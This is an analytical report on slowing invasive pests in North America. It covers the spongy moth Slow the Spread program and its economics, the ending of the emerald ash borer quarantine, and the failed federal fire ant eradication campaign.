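Heat has probably stopped the moth in eastern Virginia and North Carolina, where it has retreated from parts of the coastal plain. In experiments, high temperatures reduced the survival of eggs and caterpillars. Cold has limited the moth less in the north. It has reached high densities in northern Wisconsin and north-eastern Minnesota, where earlier models predicted that it would struggle.

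Habitat matters most in the central states. Male moths rarely cross open fields, and young caterpillars that drift onto farmland die. In a simulation by Walter and colleagues, the moth spread more slowly where forests were less connected, mainly because of these caterpillar deaths. Farmland along the Illinois-Indiana border would therefore have slowed the moth even without treatment.

The best evidence that the program itself slows the moth comes from the years after a budget cut. Managers narrowed the action area from 100 kilometres to 90 in 2007 and 80 in 2008, and the moth then spread faster in the strip they had stopped treating. They restored the full width in 2010. Large outbreaks behind the front in 2008 make this weaker evidence than a planned experiment would provide, but the colony model would predict faster spread in the untreated strip.

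The northern results also fit the model. In the north, where heat and farmland did less to slow the moth, it spread 9.6 kilometres a year. That is 51% below the historical rate, close to the predicted 54%. A reduction of about half is therefore a more believable estimate of the program's own effect than 87%. Over 20 years, a reduction of that size would have kept the moth out of a strip nearly 200 kilometres wide.

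### What more money buys

Slow the Spread cost $238 million from 2000 to 2020, or about $11.3 million a year. The Forest Service paid $183 million of this, and the states paid most of the rest. That is very little for a front more than 2,000 kilometres long, and a small fraction of what Australia spends on fighting fire ants. The program is cheap because it treats little land.

Tobin estimated how the spread rate would change with the budget. He assumed that managers with less money would narrow the action area and treat only the colonies farthest from the front.

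| Width of action area | Yearly cost | Predicted spread, km a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | $13.0 million | 4.9 |
| 80 km | $10.2 million | 7.8 |
| 60 km | $7.0 million | 10.7 |
| 40 km | $4.8 million | 13.6 |

Across this range, slowing the moth by another kilometre a year costs a little under $1 million a year. These figures are rough because Tobin had spread rates for the full program and two estimates for no program, and he drew a straight line between them. He acknowledged that he had no data for anything in between.

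The program later did better than Tobin's line predicted. Federal funding fell to $7 million in 2018, and with a typical state contribution the total would have been about $9.5 million. By his estimate, the moth should have spread about 8.5 kilometres a year at that level of funding, but the program met its goal every year from 2013 to 2020. The treated area fell from 269,000 hectares in 2004 to 120,000 in 2020. Managers may have become better at choosing which colonies to treat. Many of the earlier treatments may also have made little difference, or natural conditions may have become less favourable to the moth.

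In 2012 and 2013 managers tried to save money by spacing traps 3 kilometres apart throughout the action area, but they failed to find new colonies reliably. They went back to 2 kilometres in the nearer half and kept the wider spacing in the rest, which still saves about $1.17 million a year. Trapping has to continue whatever the budget, so cuts fall mainly on treatment.

### Testing the benefit-cost ratios

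Most estimates put the program's benefits at about three or four times its costs. The U.S. Forest Service's *Slowing the Spread of Gypsy Moth* gives a ratio of more than 3 to 1, and Tobin cites about 4 to 1. A 2008 study by the economist Erin Sills found a ratio of about 3 to 1 and a net benefit of $21 to $33 million between 2006 and 2026. Together, those two results imply costs of about $10 to $17 million, so they probably describe the return on roughly one year of spending.

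Many of these estimates rest on work by the forest economist W. A. Leuschner in the 1990s. He valued the timber, recreation and garden trees that people would lose if the moth arrived sooner, along with the cost of spraying and clearing up. Benefits were 2.78 times costs if the moth did damage only in the first year after its arrival, and 21.6 times costs if it did the same damage every year. Outbreaks typically recur every five to ten years and last one to three, so neither assumption is realistic and the true ratio should be somewhere between the two.

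The Indiana Department of Natural Resources still uses Leuschner's values in its yearly analyses. It calculated a ratio of 12.1 to 1 in its *Economic Analysis* (2024), 8.5 to 1 the following year and 260 to 1 in its *Economic Analysis* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the 10-moth line in Indiana | 150.4 miles | 135 miles |
| Estimated benefit | $4.14 million | $3.72 million |
| Area treated | 24,524 acres | 650 acres |
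| Cost | $341,473 | $14,302 |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $12.10 | $260 |

The benefit fell by 10% and the cost by 96%. Indiana DNR calculates the benefit by multiplying the length of the front by the 7.3 miles a year it assumes the program slows the moth, and then by $3,775 for each mile of slowing per mile of front. The calculation doesn't include the number of acres treated, so although Indiana treated just two sites in Huntington County in 2026, it counted the same reduction in spread as in 2024. If it had treated nothing and spent only the $10,785 it lists for administration, the benefit-cost ratio would have been 345 to 1.

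Both analyses also leave out much of the cost, because neither has a separate line for the trap network that shows which 650 acres to treat. Illinois, Indiana and Ohio together had about 26,000 traps a year between 2000 and 2020, and each trap cost about $101 in 2020, including overheads. If a third of those traps were in Indiana, they would cost about $880,000 a year. Adding that to the costs for both years lowers the benefit-cost ratio to 3.4 to 1 for 2024 and 4.2 to 1 for 2026, in line with the national estimates.

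Other errors bias the estimated benefit in both directions. Indiana DNR uses the lower of Leuschner's two damage values and doesn't appear to adjust it for inflation, although prices have more than doubled since 1991. Both choices understate the benefit. But it also credits the program with a 60% reduction from the national historical rate of spread, which overstates the benefit because Indiana's farmland would slow the moth anyway. It supports that assumption with the recent spread in Indiana, which averaged 5.9 kilometres a year for 2020 to 2023 and −2.1 for 2022 to 2025. Within the later period the front advanced 17.4 kilometres in one year and retreated 13.6 the next, so a four-year average is weak evidence of what the treatments achieved.

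A better analysis would estimate what each part of the program adds. About the first $4 million pays for finding colonies, which doesn't slow the spread unless someone treats them. Beyond that, removing a dense colony 50 kilometres ahead of the front may be worth far more than three times its cost, while treating a sparse one next to the front may be worth nothing. An average benefit-cost ratio can justify keeping the program, but managers can't use it to decide how large the program should be.

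The Forest Service has been revisiting the economics. Sonia Bruck, an economist at its Southern Research Station, spoke at a May 2026 webinar on the subject, announced in *Tracking Spongy Moth Defoliations and the Economics of Slowing the Spread* (U.S. Forest Service, 2026). Indiana DNR cites her estimate that the moth would spread 12.2 miles (19.6 kilometres) a year without the program, the same historical rate the program has used since 2000. Indiana's 2026 analysis therefore has a new citation, but its baseline is unchanged and its damage values date from 1991.

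### Funding in 2026

In April 2026 the Forest Service awarded $4.7 million to the Slow the Spread Foundation, the non-profit that passes federal money to the states, according to HigherGov (2026), which republishes government grant records. The grant runs for five years, but it is probably just the 2026 instalment, because the Forest Service normally makes a new award every year and $4.7 million would barely cover one year of trapping. Total federal funding for 2026 may be higher, because the Forest Service has traditionally paid for mating disruption flights through a separate contract. Federal funding averaged $8.7 million a year from 2000 to 2020.

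The wider budget for forest health work on state and private land has been under threat. The administration requested nothing for it for the 2026 fiscal year, and Congress provided $42 million, according to the Council of Western State Foresters' *USDA Forest Service Budget Highlights*. That was $10 million more than in 2024, but the increase probably went to controlling another insect, the spruce budworm. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Sen. Collins Announces Release of $10 million Secured for Spruce Budworm Mitigation* describes a $10 million grant to protect forests in Maine.

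State and local programs may not receive the money Congress appropriates for them. In 2025 the Forest Service diverted as much as $43 million from state and local grants to pay for staff cuts, according to E&E News' *Forest chief bows to Congress on state and local grants*. Its chief, Tom Schultz, has since promised to spend what Congress provides. The administration's 2027 budget request again proposes ending all funding for state, private and tribal forestry, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

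The U.S. Forest Service reports that it completed the 2026 treatments with partners in 11 states. Wisconsin DATCP's *DATCP to Host Public Meetings on 2026 Spongy Moth Treatment Plans* (2026) lists eight counties in that state for spraying. Missing a year would matter more than the small treated area suggests, because colonies that crews could have removed with one flight would have another season to grow, and without traps nobody would know where they were.

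Tobin thought the same approach could work against other pests that spread by long jumps and have not yet filled their potential range. He set three conditions: managers must be able to detect sparse populations, they must have an effective treatment, and the benefits must exceed the costs. When he wrote in 2008, there was already interest in a similar program for the emerald ash borer.

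## The case for ending the quarantine: emerald ash borer

Slow the Spread works because a cheap trap can detect a spongy moth colony while it is still sparse. Nobody has an equally good trap for the emerald ash borer. The US government first tried to eradicate the beetle, then relied on a quarantine to limit its spread. On January 14, 2021, it ended the quarantine and redirected the money to reducing the beetle's damage.

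### Felling the trees

The early eradication campaigns removed the beetle's food by felling the ash trees around each infested tree, ideally in winter while the larvae were still under the bark. Michigan, Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Maryland tried to eradicate the beetle, according to *Anti Beetle Tree Cutting*, a report in the landscaping trade press.

Maryland's first campaign started unusually well. On August 28, 2003, a state inspector found infested trees at a single nursery in Prince George's County, near Washington, DC. Officials asked anyone who had bought an ash there since April 1 to call a hotline, so the infested stock had probably been on sale for five months at most. Lawn & Landscape's *Maryland Attacks Ash Borers* reported that inspectors recovered trees from 13 sites and found larvae in 15 trees. About ten trees from the nursery stood near a school in Fairfax, Virginia, where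 the county had to destroy 200 ashes. Sales records did not always show who had received an ash, because landscapers often order one kind of tree and receive another. Around the nursery, crews set out to destroy 570 ashes within half a mile (800 metres).

They finished in March 2004, but the beetle turned up in the same county in 2006, according to the Maryland Department of Agriculture. The state then tripled the zone's radius to 1.5 miles (2.4 kilometres) around each infested tree, making its area nine times as large, and began cutting 25,000 ashes across 11,500 acres. This campaign also failed. *Quantifying the Impact of Woodpecker Predation on Population Dynamics* describes research sites in the south-west of Prince George's County and neighbouring Charles County where surveyors first detected the beetle in 2010.

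Canada tried to hold the beetle at a fixed line by clearing the ash from a strip of south-western Ontario between Lake St. Clair and Lake Erie, but the beetle was soon living east of it. By 2007 it occupied four Ontario counties and threatened about a million ash trees in Essex County alone (Marchant 2007, *Managing the emerald ash borer in Canada*). The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA), the country's plant health regulator, switched to slowing the spread. Eradication was not feasible, largely because ash was so common and the beetle so hard to find early (CFIA 2025).

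Money was also short. One year's federal budget allotted only $10 million to the program in Indiana, Ohio and Michigan. Ohio had received $1.25 million of that when Lawn & Landscape's *Excess of Ash Borers, Shortage of Funds Mean Trouble for Ohio* described the state's turn to containment. Ohio kept its ban on moving firewood and ash out of the infested north-west and planned more than 15,000 "detection trees". Workers girdle these ashes by cutting away a ring of bark, which attracts nearby beetles, and later fell them to look for larvae. Even if Ohio had spent all $1.25 million on these trees, it would have had only about $83 for each.

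### Why people find the beetle late

The larvae are hidden under the bark, and a tree shows few symptoms until it contains a lot of them. CFIA estimates that visible decline can take two or three years to appear in lightly affected areas. Traps also usually start catching beetles only when the local population is already large, because there is no effective pheromone lure. APHIS, the US agency that ran the quarantine, found that a population had typically been present for at least three to five years when a survey first detected it.

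Some infestations were older when discovered. In Ulster County, New York, surveyors found the beetle in 2010, probably about eight years after it arrived. Connecticut has an unusually long record because researchers spent ten years counting the ash borers caught by a native digging wasp, *Cerceris fumipennis*, which hunts beetles and carries them to its nest. Ash borers made up 8.7% of the wasps' catch in the first year they were detected, a share that *Temporal and spatial dynamics of the emerald ash borer invasion in Connecticut* matches to the fifth year of a typical infestation.

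A lag of that length makes felling much harder. CFIA estimates that adult beetles spread an average of 1.5 to 3 kilometres a year by flight, so after three to five years the population could extend 4.5 to 15 kilometres from its starting point, over an area of about 60 to 700 square kilometres. Maryland's half-mile circle covered 2 square kilometres. Field studies found no larval tunnels more than 750 metres from a known starting point, which suggests that such a circle could work in an infestation's first year. Maryland may have acted early enough at the nursery but missed an infested tree that someone had already planted elsewhere.

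The lag also undermines a quarantine, because officials can't restrict shipments from a county until they know it is infested. Builders planted large numbers of ash trees during the Midwestern housing boom that began in the 1990s, and many bought them from nurseries that turned out to be heavily infested. When a better trap became available in 2007, surveyors found long-standing infestations in residential areas, and the number of quarantined counties jumped.

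### How the quarantine ended

The federal quarantine began in 2003 with 13 counties in Michigan. Businesses had to treat ash wood and hardwood firewood before sending it out of the area, for example by heating it or removing the bark. Since no treatment worked for live ash trees, nurseries couldn't ship them out at all.

By 2012 the beetle was in 15 states, and APHIS told Congress that it had given up on eradication because it lacked the tools. The agency aimed to keep people from spreading the beetle and to detect new infestations early, but it also asked for less money. It preferred to spend on pests it could eradicate, such as the Asian longhorned beetle, which it was eliminating from one area after another.

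In the same year a federal order let ash products, including untreated logs, move freely between states within any continuous quarantined area. The agency moved its resources to the outlying areas. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left any uninfested woods inside the quarantined area with less protection.

The agency began discussing an end to the quarantine with state officials and conservation groups in 2015 and formally proposed it in September 2018. It stopped paying for trapping surveys in 2019 and published the final rule in December 2020.

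The agency's main argument for ending the quarantine was its size. By 2018 it had grown from 13 counties to more than 1,100, covering almost 880,000 square miles (2.3 million square kilometres), over a quarter of the contiguous United States. In the 2016 fiscal year alone, the agency issued 16 orders to extend the quarantine, one of which added 44 counties. It had never been able to release an area from this quarantine, although it had released several from the one for the longhorned beetle.

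The agency also argued that more money would not fix these problems. Its traps detected the beetle too late, and the rules could not stop beetles from flying long distances or private individuals from moving firewood. Resources for enforcement had declined while the area to police kept growing. Ending the rules would free money for biological control and for research on trees that survive the beetle.

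Critics suspected a political motive. In its *Availability of the Proposal to Remove the Domestic Quarantine* (2018), APHIS had presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut regulations that had "outlived their usefulness". In the final rule, the agency denied that it wanted to cut regulations regardless of whether they worked. Both statements can be true if the quarantine had become useless, but the critics disputed that it had.

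### Objections from the states and tribes

Only 25 of the 146 comments on the proposed rule supported it as written. The other 121 were not all opposed. Several said the end of the quarantine was probably inevitable and asked for time to prepare. Others proposed alternatives, including felling every ash in the country, which the agency called impracticable. Another suggestion was to keep the quarantine only along the edge of the infested area. The agency replied that the 2012 order had already done this and that the beetle had kept spreading.

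Western states had the strongest case for delay. The Rocky Mountains and the nearly ash-free Great Plains lay between them and the beetle, so they expected it to arrive only if people carried it. Much of their native ash grows along rivers, where its loss could increase flooding. APHIS accepted that the beetle might reach the West sooner without federal rules, but called the increase in risk "difficult to quantify". The agency knew of no study of what the beetle would do there. It postponed the final rule so that states could write their own restrictions, and helped develop a template.

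Several Native American tribes also objected, because ash has economic, cultural and religious importance for them. The four federally recognised tribes in Maine asked for a delay until more work had been done to protect the state's ash. The agency offered training instead, and a workshop in May 2019 taught members of nine tribes to survey for the beetle and choose which trees to save.

### How much time did the quarantine buy?

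The growth from 13 counties to 1,100 shows that the quarantine did not stop the beetle, but not whether the beetle would have spread faster without it. Slow the Spread would also fail if judged by whether it stopped the pest, since the spongy moth has kept advancing. The county count is also a poor measure of speed, because some of the increase came from better traps finding old infestations, and some commenters lived in quarantined areas where surveys had found few or no beetles.

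In 2018 APHIS thought that the quarantine had probably slowed the spread and delayed losses. In the final rule, the agency was less confident, saying that regulation "may" slow the spread and that the difference would be significant only if the quarantine blocked all or most of the beetle's routes. That condition is too strict, because if a quarantine prevents even a third of the long jumps, some towns will keep their trees for years longer.

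The agency's emphasis on flight is also hard to reconcile with how far the beetle has spread. A circle with the same area as the 2018 quarantine would have a radius of about 850 kilometres. If the beetle started spreading in the early 1990s, it would have needed to cover more than 30 kilometres a year to reach that distance, at least ten times the average that CFIA gives for flight. The true rate was lower because the quarantined area was larger than the infested one, but people must still have caused most of the long-distance spread, and a quarantine can reduce spread by people.

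APHIS estimated that businesses would save between $9.8 million and $27.8 million a year if every sawmill, pallet maker and firewood producer under its agreements stopped treating wood for the beetle. The midpoint was $18.8 million after small extra export costs. APHIS also listed the costs that a newly infested community would face, but did not estimate how many more communities would face them, or how much sooner, if the quarantine ended.

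The damage is much larger than those savings. *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding approach* repeats an estimate that each year the beetle costs local governments about $850 million to remove, replace and treat trees, and homeowners $380 million in lost property value. Economists had earlier used a different method, simulating the beetle's spread through 25 states from 2009 to 2019 and adding up the discounted cost of treating, removing and replacing ash on developed land. Their total was $10.7 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year. Neither figure includes the ecological damage in forests.

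The damage was $1.23 billion a year, so an increase of only about 1.5% would cancel out the $18.8 million that businesses save. This comparison is crude because it leaves out what the agency saved on enforcement, and much of the damage was in places already infested. But the beetle could still spread much further, since known infestations covered just over 27% of the native range of ash in the contiguous United States when the quarantine ended.

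The Canadian economists Hope, McKenney and colleagues (2021) did the calculation that the US agency did not. In *Canadian efforts to slow the spread of Emerald Ash Borer*, they simulated the beetle's spread under regulations of varying effectiveness. For each case, they estimated when the beetle would reach different places, when the ash there would die, and how much owners would gain by paying for removal and replacement later. Once regulation prevented more than about 25% of the spread caused by people, its benefits exceeded its costs by $23 million to $240 million in present value, not counting any environmental benefits.

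In *Emerald ash borer, Agrilus planipennis*, CFIA uses a lower threshold from a 2020 government report by Hope, Sun and colleagues. By that estimate, regulation could be worth its cost even if it slowed the spread into new areas by only 10%. The two thresholds may be compatible, because a rule that blocks a quarter of human transport could slow the overall spread by much less than a quarter. But both are break-even points, and neither measures how effective the regulations actually were.

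They are also hard to apply to the United States. CFIA suspects that the beetle spreads mainly because private individuals move untreated firewood, and it doesn't consider commercial shipments a major route. If the same is true in the United States, the federal quarantine might have missed the 25% threshold even with perfect compliance, because it didn't apply to private firewood. This is a better argument for ending the quarantine than the number of counties.

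A US model supports quarantines more strongly. Emma Hudgins and colleagues modelled how to split a fixed budget between quarantines and biological control to save the most street trees. Downs and Greenwood report in *Quarantines Remain Key Part of Emerald Ash Borer Control, Study Finds* that the best plans protected up to a million more trees by 2050 than biological control alone, and saved $629 million in removal and replacement. These plans spent 98 to 99% of the money on quarantines, though any plan that spent at least 20% on them did fairly well. The modelled quarantines protect city centres, which the old federal rules did not, so the results support a better quarantine rather than a return to the one that ended. Greenwood is also not neutral, since the article presents the views of The Nature Conservancy, which campaigns against moving firewood.

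Canada has kept its quarantine but may soon loosen it. In 2025 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) consulted the public on four options, from keeping the current county-by-county rules to full deregulation. It recommended treating Ontario, Quebec, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia as one regulated area. People could then move ash freely within the four provinces but not out of them, and the agency could stop its yearly surveys there. The agency concedes that the beetle might spread faster into the remaining healthy stands, including those of black ash, which many Indigenous peoples use for baskets and ceremonies. The plan resembles what the United States did in 2012.

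### The beetle's spread since 2021

The number of infested states rose from 31 to 35 between the proposal in September 2018 and the final rule in December 2020, and has since risen to 37. This count shows no sudden acceleration, but it is a crude measure, because a state counts as infested after one find and few states with abundant ash were left. The beetle is still spreading within states it has already reached. Texas confirmed it in eight new counties in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas A&M Forest Service detects emerald ash borer in five additional counties* (2026).

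The beetle has also crossed the Rockies, as the western states feared. Oregon found its first infestation in 2022. Assuming a lag of three to five years between arrival and detection, the beetle probably arrived between 2017 and 2019, while the quarantine was still in force. In June 2026 it turned up in three more communities in the northern Willamette Valley (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Ash Trees Face Growing Threat*). It has reached Vancouver, British Columbia, more than 1,800 kilometres west of Winnipeg, previously its westernmost known location in Canada.

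Washington state's first reported beetle appeared on a windshield near Vancouver, Washington, in August 2026. A month later, arborist Isaac Long examined a sick ash in Walla Walla County, in south-eastern Washington, and saw the small D-shaped holes that adult beetles leave. State staff found larvae in several trees, according to OPB's *'It's only a matter of time'* (2026). The usual lag between arrival and detection would date this infestation to between 2021 and 2023, after the federal rules had ended.

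That timing fits the western states' warning but doesn't confirm it. Federal rules had failed to keep the beetle out of Oregon, and they wouldn't have stopped a family from driving to Walla Walla with firewood. Washington had no firewood quarantine until 2026, and Downs and Greenwood counted only 18 states with a full or partial ban on bringing in firewood that might carry the beetle. Oregon adopted its own firewood rules before the federal quarantine ended, and the other western states could have done the same, but Washington acted only months before the first infested trees were found.

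### Wasps, insecticide and surviving trees

The main replacement for the quarantine is biological control with four species of tiny stingless wasp from the beetle's native range. One, *Oobius agrili*, lays its eggs inside beetle eggs, and the other three attack the larvae under the bark. The young wasps feed on their host and kill it. By December 2020, the government and its partners had released more than 8 million wasps in 30 states and Washington, DC, and had found their offspring in 22 states, according to APHIS's *Changes in the Approach toward Fighting the Emerald Ash Borer*. Releases continue under the *Emerald Ash Borer Biological Control Release and Recovery Guidelines 2026* (Dodge, Booth and Darling, 2026).

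The wasps can't replace a quarantine, because they breed only in ash borers and a release therefore works only where the beetle has already arrived. In 2018 the agency told the public that biological control showed the most promise for "stopping EAB's spread", but in the final rule it claimed only that the wasps protected young ash growing back in places the beetle had already infested.

The evidence for that narrower claim is good in some places. *Emerald ash borer biocontrol in ash saplings* (Duan, Bauer and Van Driesche, 2017) reports that one of the wasps, *Tetrastichus planipennisi*, had cut the beetle's population growth in southern Michigan saplings by more than half. The six study sites still had 4 to 16 healthy saplings per 100 square metres. *The role of biocontrol of emerald ash borer in protecting ash regeneration* (Duan, Van Driesche and colleagues, 2017) reports that introduced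 wasps were killing 20 to 80% of larvae in saplings and young trees in Michigan and the Northeast. A later review by Duan and Quinn (2023) describes beetle numbers falling to low densities in several regions where releases began early. Much of this research comes from scientists at the Department of Agriculture, which also runs the releases.

Suppose a beetle population would triple each generation without wasps. If wasps kill 20% of the larvae, the population still grows by a factor of 2.4, but if they kill 80%, it shrinks by 40%. It stops growing when wasps kill two-thirds of the larvae, or a smaller share if woodpeckers and disease are also killing beetles.

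Results from 2025 and 2026 are similarly uneven. *Influence of anthranilic diamide insecticides on emerald ash borer* (Wilson and York, 2026) gives rates from 11% to 60% for another of the wasps, *Spathius galinae*, and there is little data from the South. Wisconsin recovered *Oobius agrili* for the first time (Wisconsin DNR, *Wisconsin Sees First Recovery Of EAB Parasitoid Oobius Agrili*, 2026). *Larval development and parasitism of emerald ash borer* (Callahan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) showed that *Tetrastichus* and *Spathius galinae* will both attack the beetle in Oregon ash, so releases in the West have a reasonable chance of success.

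Bark thickness limits how large a tree the wasps can protect. *Tetrastichus* has an egg-laying tube 2 to 2.5 millimetres long and can't reach larvae under bark thicker than 3.2 millimetres, so it is useful mainly in young trees. *Spathius galinae* has a tube about twice as long and can reach through more than 6.5 millimetres of bark, according to *Seeking the unseen*, a review of how such wasps find their hosts. It is still uncertain whether it can keep full-grown ash alive over large areas. Wisconsin DNR hopes regrowing ash will reach maturity, "albeit as smaller trees".

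Insecticide can save large trees in cities, but it is too expensive to use on whole forests. *Managing emerald ash borer in urban forests* describes a trial that followed 300 trees in each of three cities, including Syracuse and Boulder. One third of the trees received insecticide throughout, one third received it temporarily, and one third received none. The untreated trees declined rapidly, while the treated ones stayed healthy. *Tetrastichus* wasps established in all three cities, breeding in beetles from the untreated trees. As beetle numbers fell, the researchers began taking some trees off treatment to see whether the wasps could prevent a rebound. If they can, a city would have to pay for insecticide only during the worst years. Wilson and York tested two newer insecticides that may be safer for other insects, using three doses of each on 41 young white ashes in Kentucky. Only the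 highest dose of one significantly reduced the beetles.

In some forests, a few ash trees have survived without help and still have healthy crowns years after the beetle killed nearly all the others. Researchers grafted copies of these "lingering ash" and exposed them to larvae in a greenhouse. *Select genotypes of white and green ash show heritable, elevated resistance* reports that some white and green ash can pass their resistance on to their offspring, so breeders can use them. Breeding trees takes decades, though, and ash can still produce seed each year that a place stays free of the beetle.

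## Living with fire ants in the United States

The federal campaign to eradicate the fire ant failed, even though the ant looked easier to eradicate than the ash borer. Its large mounds are easy to see, and from 1962 the United States had a bait that could kill nearly every colony in a field. Since the late 1970s, Americans have left the ant alone in most of its range and controlled it where it causes trouble.

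### Heptachlor, dieldrin and mirex

In 1949 most of the country's fire ants lived within about 50 miles (80 kilometres) of Mobile, according to Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013). The suburban building boom then carried them across the South in soil and nursery plants, and by 1957 they had reached every southern state except Kentucky and the Virginias. That year Congress gave the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) $2.4 million to join the states in a campaign against the ant.

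Crews and aircraft spread the insecticides heptachlor and dieldrin, at first at 2 pounds an acre (2.2 kilograms a hectare), according to the timeline in Drees and Gold's *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* (2003). Sports Illustrated reported in *The Deadly Spray* (1960) that both chemicals kept killing fire ants for three to five years, so one treatment also killed queens that flew in later. But heptachlor also killed quail, geese, dogs, cats and millions of fish. The American Society of Mammalogists opposed the spraying and questioned the need for it in its *Unnamed Resolution Concerning Extensive Use of Dieldrin in the Southeastern United States*. Only two southeastern states ranked the ant among their twenty worst insect pests, and it rarely ate crops.

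In 1962 USDA switched to a bait of corn grits and soybean oil, like the one Australia later used, but with 0.3% mirex, a slow poison. It had to be slow so that workers had time to carry the oil home and share it with the queen. According to Williams in *The Development of Toxic Baits for the Control of the Imported Fire Ant*, such a poison should kill fewer than 15% of workers in the first day and more than 85% within 14 days. USDA tested 7,110 chemicals, plant extracts and special formulations over 23 years, and only two poisons reached the market in fire ant baits.

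Mirex worked very well in early trials. Banks, Lofgren and colleagues (1964), in *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies*, counted 750 colonies on 33 sample plots before an aircraft treated the surrounding 960 acres, and one colony eight months later.

Between 1962 and 1978 the campaign spread mirex bait on 140 million acres (57 million hectares), counting repeat treatments. Drees and Gold put the area treated at least once at about 46.6 million acres. That is almost exactly a third of the total, so they or their source may have assumed that every acre was treated three times.

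The usual figure for the campaign's cost is $200 million. Budget tables in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Fire Ant Eradication Program* (1975), the record of a June hearing, add up to $131 million in federal and state money from 1958 to 1975. Spending had reached about $16 million a year by then, and three more years at that rate would have brought the total to about $180 million. The infested area grew from 26 million acres in 1959 to 133 million in 1975.

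### How complete the kill had to be

The campaign's aim was never clear. *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants*, a theoretical appraisal by Lofgren and Weidhaas (1972), describes the 1957 objective as "control and containment" of the ant within its range at the time, but Sports Illustrated reported that Congress had voted the money for "eradication".

In 1967 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that eradication was biologically and technically infeasible. USDA responded with a trial on 2 million acres in Georgia. J. Phil Campbell, USDA's under secretary, told the 1975 hearing that the trial had eradicated the ant from the whole area by 1969. He said further treatment had pushed Georgia's ants back to the south-western corner of the state by 1971. USDA then cut treatment to once a year, and the ants spread over more of Georgia than before.

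The trial suggests that repeated treatment can clear a large area, but not that the area will stay clear. Campbell also gave the committee no survey results for the 2 million acres, so it is hard to know whether the ants were gone or only too scarce to find.

Eradicating fire ants requires a very high kill rate because there are so many colonies. The plots in the 1964 trial were about an acre each and averaged 23 colonies. At that density, 2 million acres would hold 46 million colonies. The table shows how many would survive repeated treatments if each one killed the same share of the remaining colonies.

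| Share killed by each treatment | Left after one | Left after two | Left after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 million | 460,000 | 46,000 |
| 99% | 460,000 | 4,600 | 46 |
| 99.87% (the 1964 result) | 61,000 | 82 | Probably none |

Each of three treatments would have to kill about 99.7% of colonies to leave fewer than one on average. The 1964 trial killed a higher share than that, so Campbell had some reason to be confident. But Oklahoma State University says the best products now available usually kill 80–90%.

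The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that survivors are scattered at random and that no new colonies appear between treatments. If aircraft miss the same 1% of the land every time, 460,000 colonies survive however often the aircraft return. New queens can also escape because, as Campbell explained, a queen has no foraging workers for 15 to 18 days after she lands and starts laying, and the bait lasts only two or three days. In many areas queens mate during most of the year, so some are always in this protected stage. USDA therefore wanted at least three treatments within 10 to 15 months.

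The campaign never came close to treating the ant's whole range three times in 15 months. Treating 133 million acres three times would have meant covering about 400 million acres, and the campaign's busiest year covered 14.5 million. Over 18 years, the federal and state governments treated a total of 129 million acres, not enough to cover the 1975 range once.

### Why the campaign failed

USDA announced in 1975 that it would end the joint program, saying that environmental restrictions had forced it into a policy of "living with the ants". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had sued in August 1970 to stop the use of the insecticide mirex. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* (1971), a federal judge in the District of Columbia declined to rule on the program's merits but required USDA to follow the procedures of a new environmental law. USDA cut treatment to once a year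 because of public concern and uncertainty about whether mirex caused cancer. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the same limit and banned aerial treatment in coastal counties and near water or dense forest.

The dates don't support this explanation. The infested area grew by 100 million acres between 1959 and 1971, before the EPA restricted anything, and by another 7 million in the next four years. These are rough survey figures, but they show that the campaign was failing long before the restrictions. In 1965, the government's auditor had already reported that the infested area had grown by 11 million acres despite $24.7 million in spending.

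The campaign ended because of mirex's toxic effects. John Quarles, the EPA's deputy administrator, told the hearing that in one test a single particle of bait paralysed or killed 84% of blue crabs. Mirex had shown signs of causing cancer in mice and rats, and the USDA had found residues in 87% of 77 samples of beef fat. Campbell answered that monitoring had found no actual harm to wildlife. The EPA cancelled mirex's registrations in 1977 according to Drees and Gold, or in 1978 according to Williams.

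Direct evidence shows that ants return to cleared ground. In April 1980 researchers tested a newer bait on one-acre plots in northern Florida. Six weeks later the population index had fallen by at least 90%, but by September new colonies had appeared, Williams reports. Small plots surrounded by ants are an extreme case, and the University of Tennessee notes that ants return to larger treated areas more slowly. But Campbell estimated that queens can land 1 to 12 miles from their nest, so new queens could still have reached the edges of even a large cleared area.

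The campaign certainly left colonies alive as well. eXtension's *Imported Fire Ant History* describes finding every colony in an area as nearly impossible. Even before the EPA's restrictions, the 1971 program left out land near lakes and streams, according to *The Use of Mirex in Control of the Imported Fire Ant*. It is often hard to tell whether ants on treated land came from these survivors or from outside, but either source would have been enough to reverse the effect of a single treatment.

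The idea that mirex helped the fire ant by killing its competitors has the weakest evidence. It is plausible, because baits kill native ants that compete with fire ants and eat their newly mated queens. The University of Tennessee warns that an area can become more infested than it was originally within a year or two after treatment stops. The loss of native ants may have worsened infestations on treated land, but it can't explain how the fire ant spread to places that nobody had treated.

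The biologist E. O. Wilson had called the campaign the "Vietnam of entomology" by 1975, when the journalist Jane Brody reported the remark. Nautilus later applied the phrase to the mirex program, while the University of Mississippi (2004) applied it to the ants themselves and then explained that Wilson meant a 20-year, $200 million campaign. If the remark dates from 1975, it can't have included those figures, because the campaign was then 18 years old and had cost about $131 million.

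### Quarantine, bait and natural enemies

The federal quarantine began in 1958 and remains in force. In 2013, nursery growers in McMinnville, Tennessee, were still soaking roots in the insecticide chlorpyrifos to comply with it. Aubuchon and Vander Meer (2008), in *Areawide Suppression of Fire Ants*, credited the quarantine with limiting the ant's spread but expected the ant to keep expanding north and west.

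Inside the infested area, the aim since the 1980s has been to prevent problems on particular sites. The most popular approach is the Two-Step Method, in which a landowner spreads bait over the whole property, then treats any mounds that are still a nuisance. Drees and Gold advise against it where there are few mounds or where native ants are worth keeping. A golf course might use a longer-lasting insecticide on its putting greens and only the Two-Step Method on the fairways. Doing nothing is also an option where fire ants are scarce and cause no trouble, according to Texas A&M (2013).

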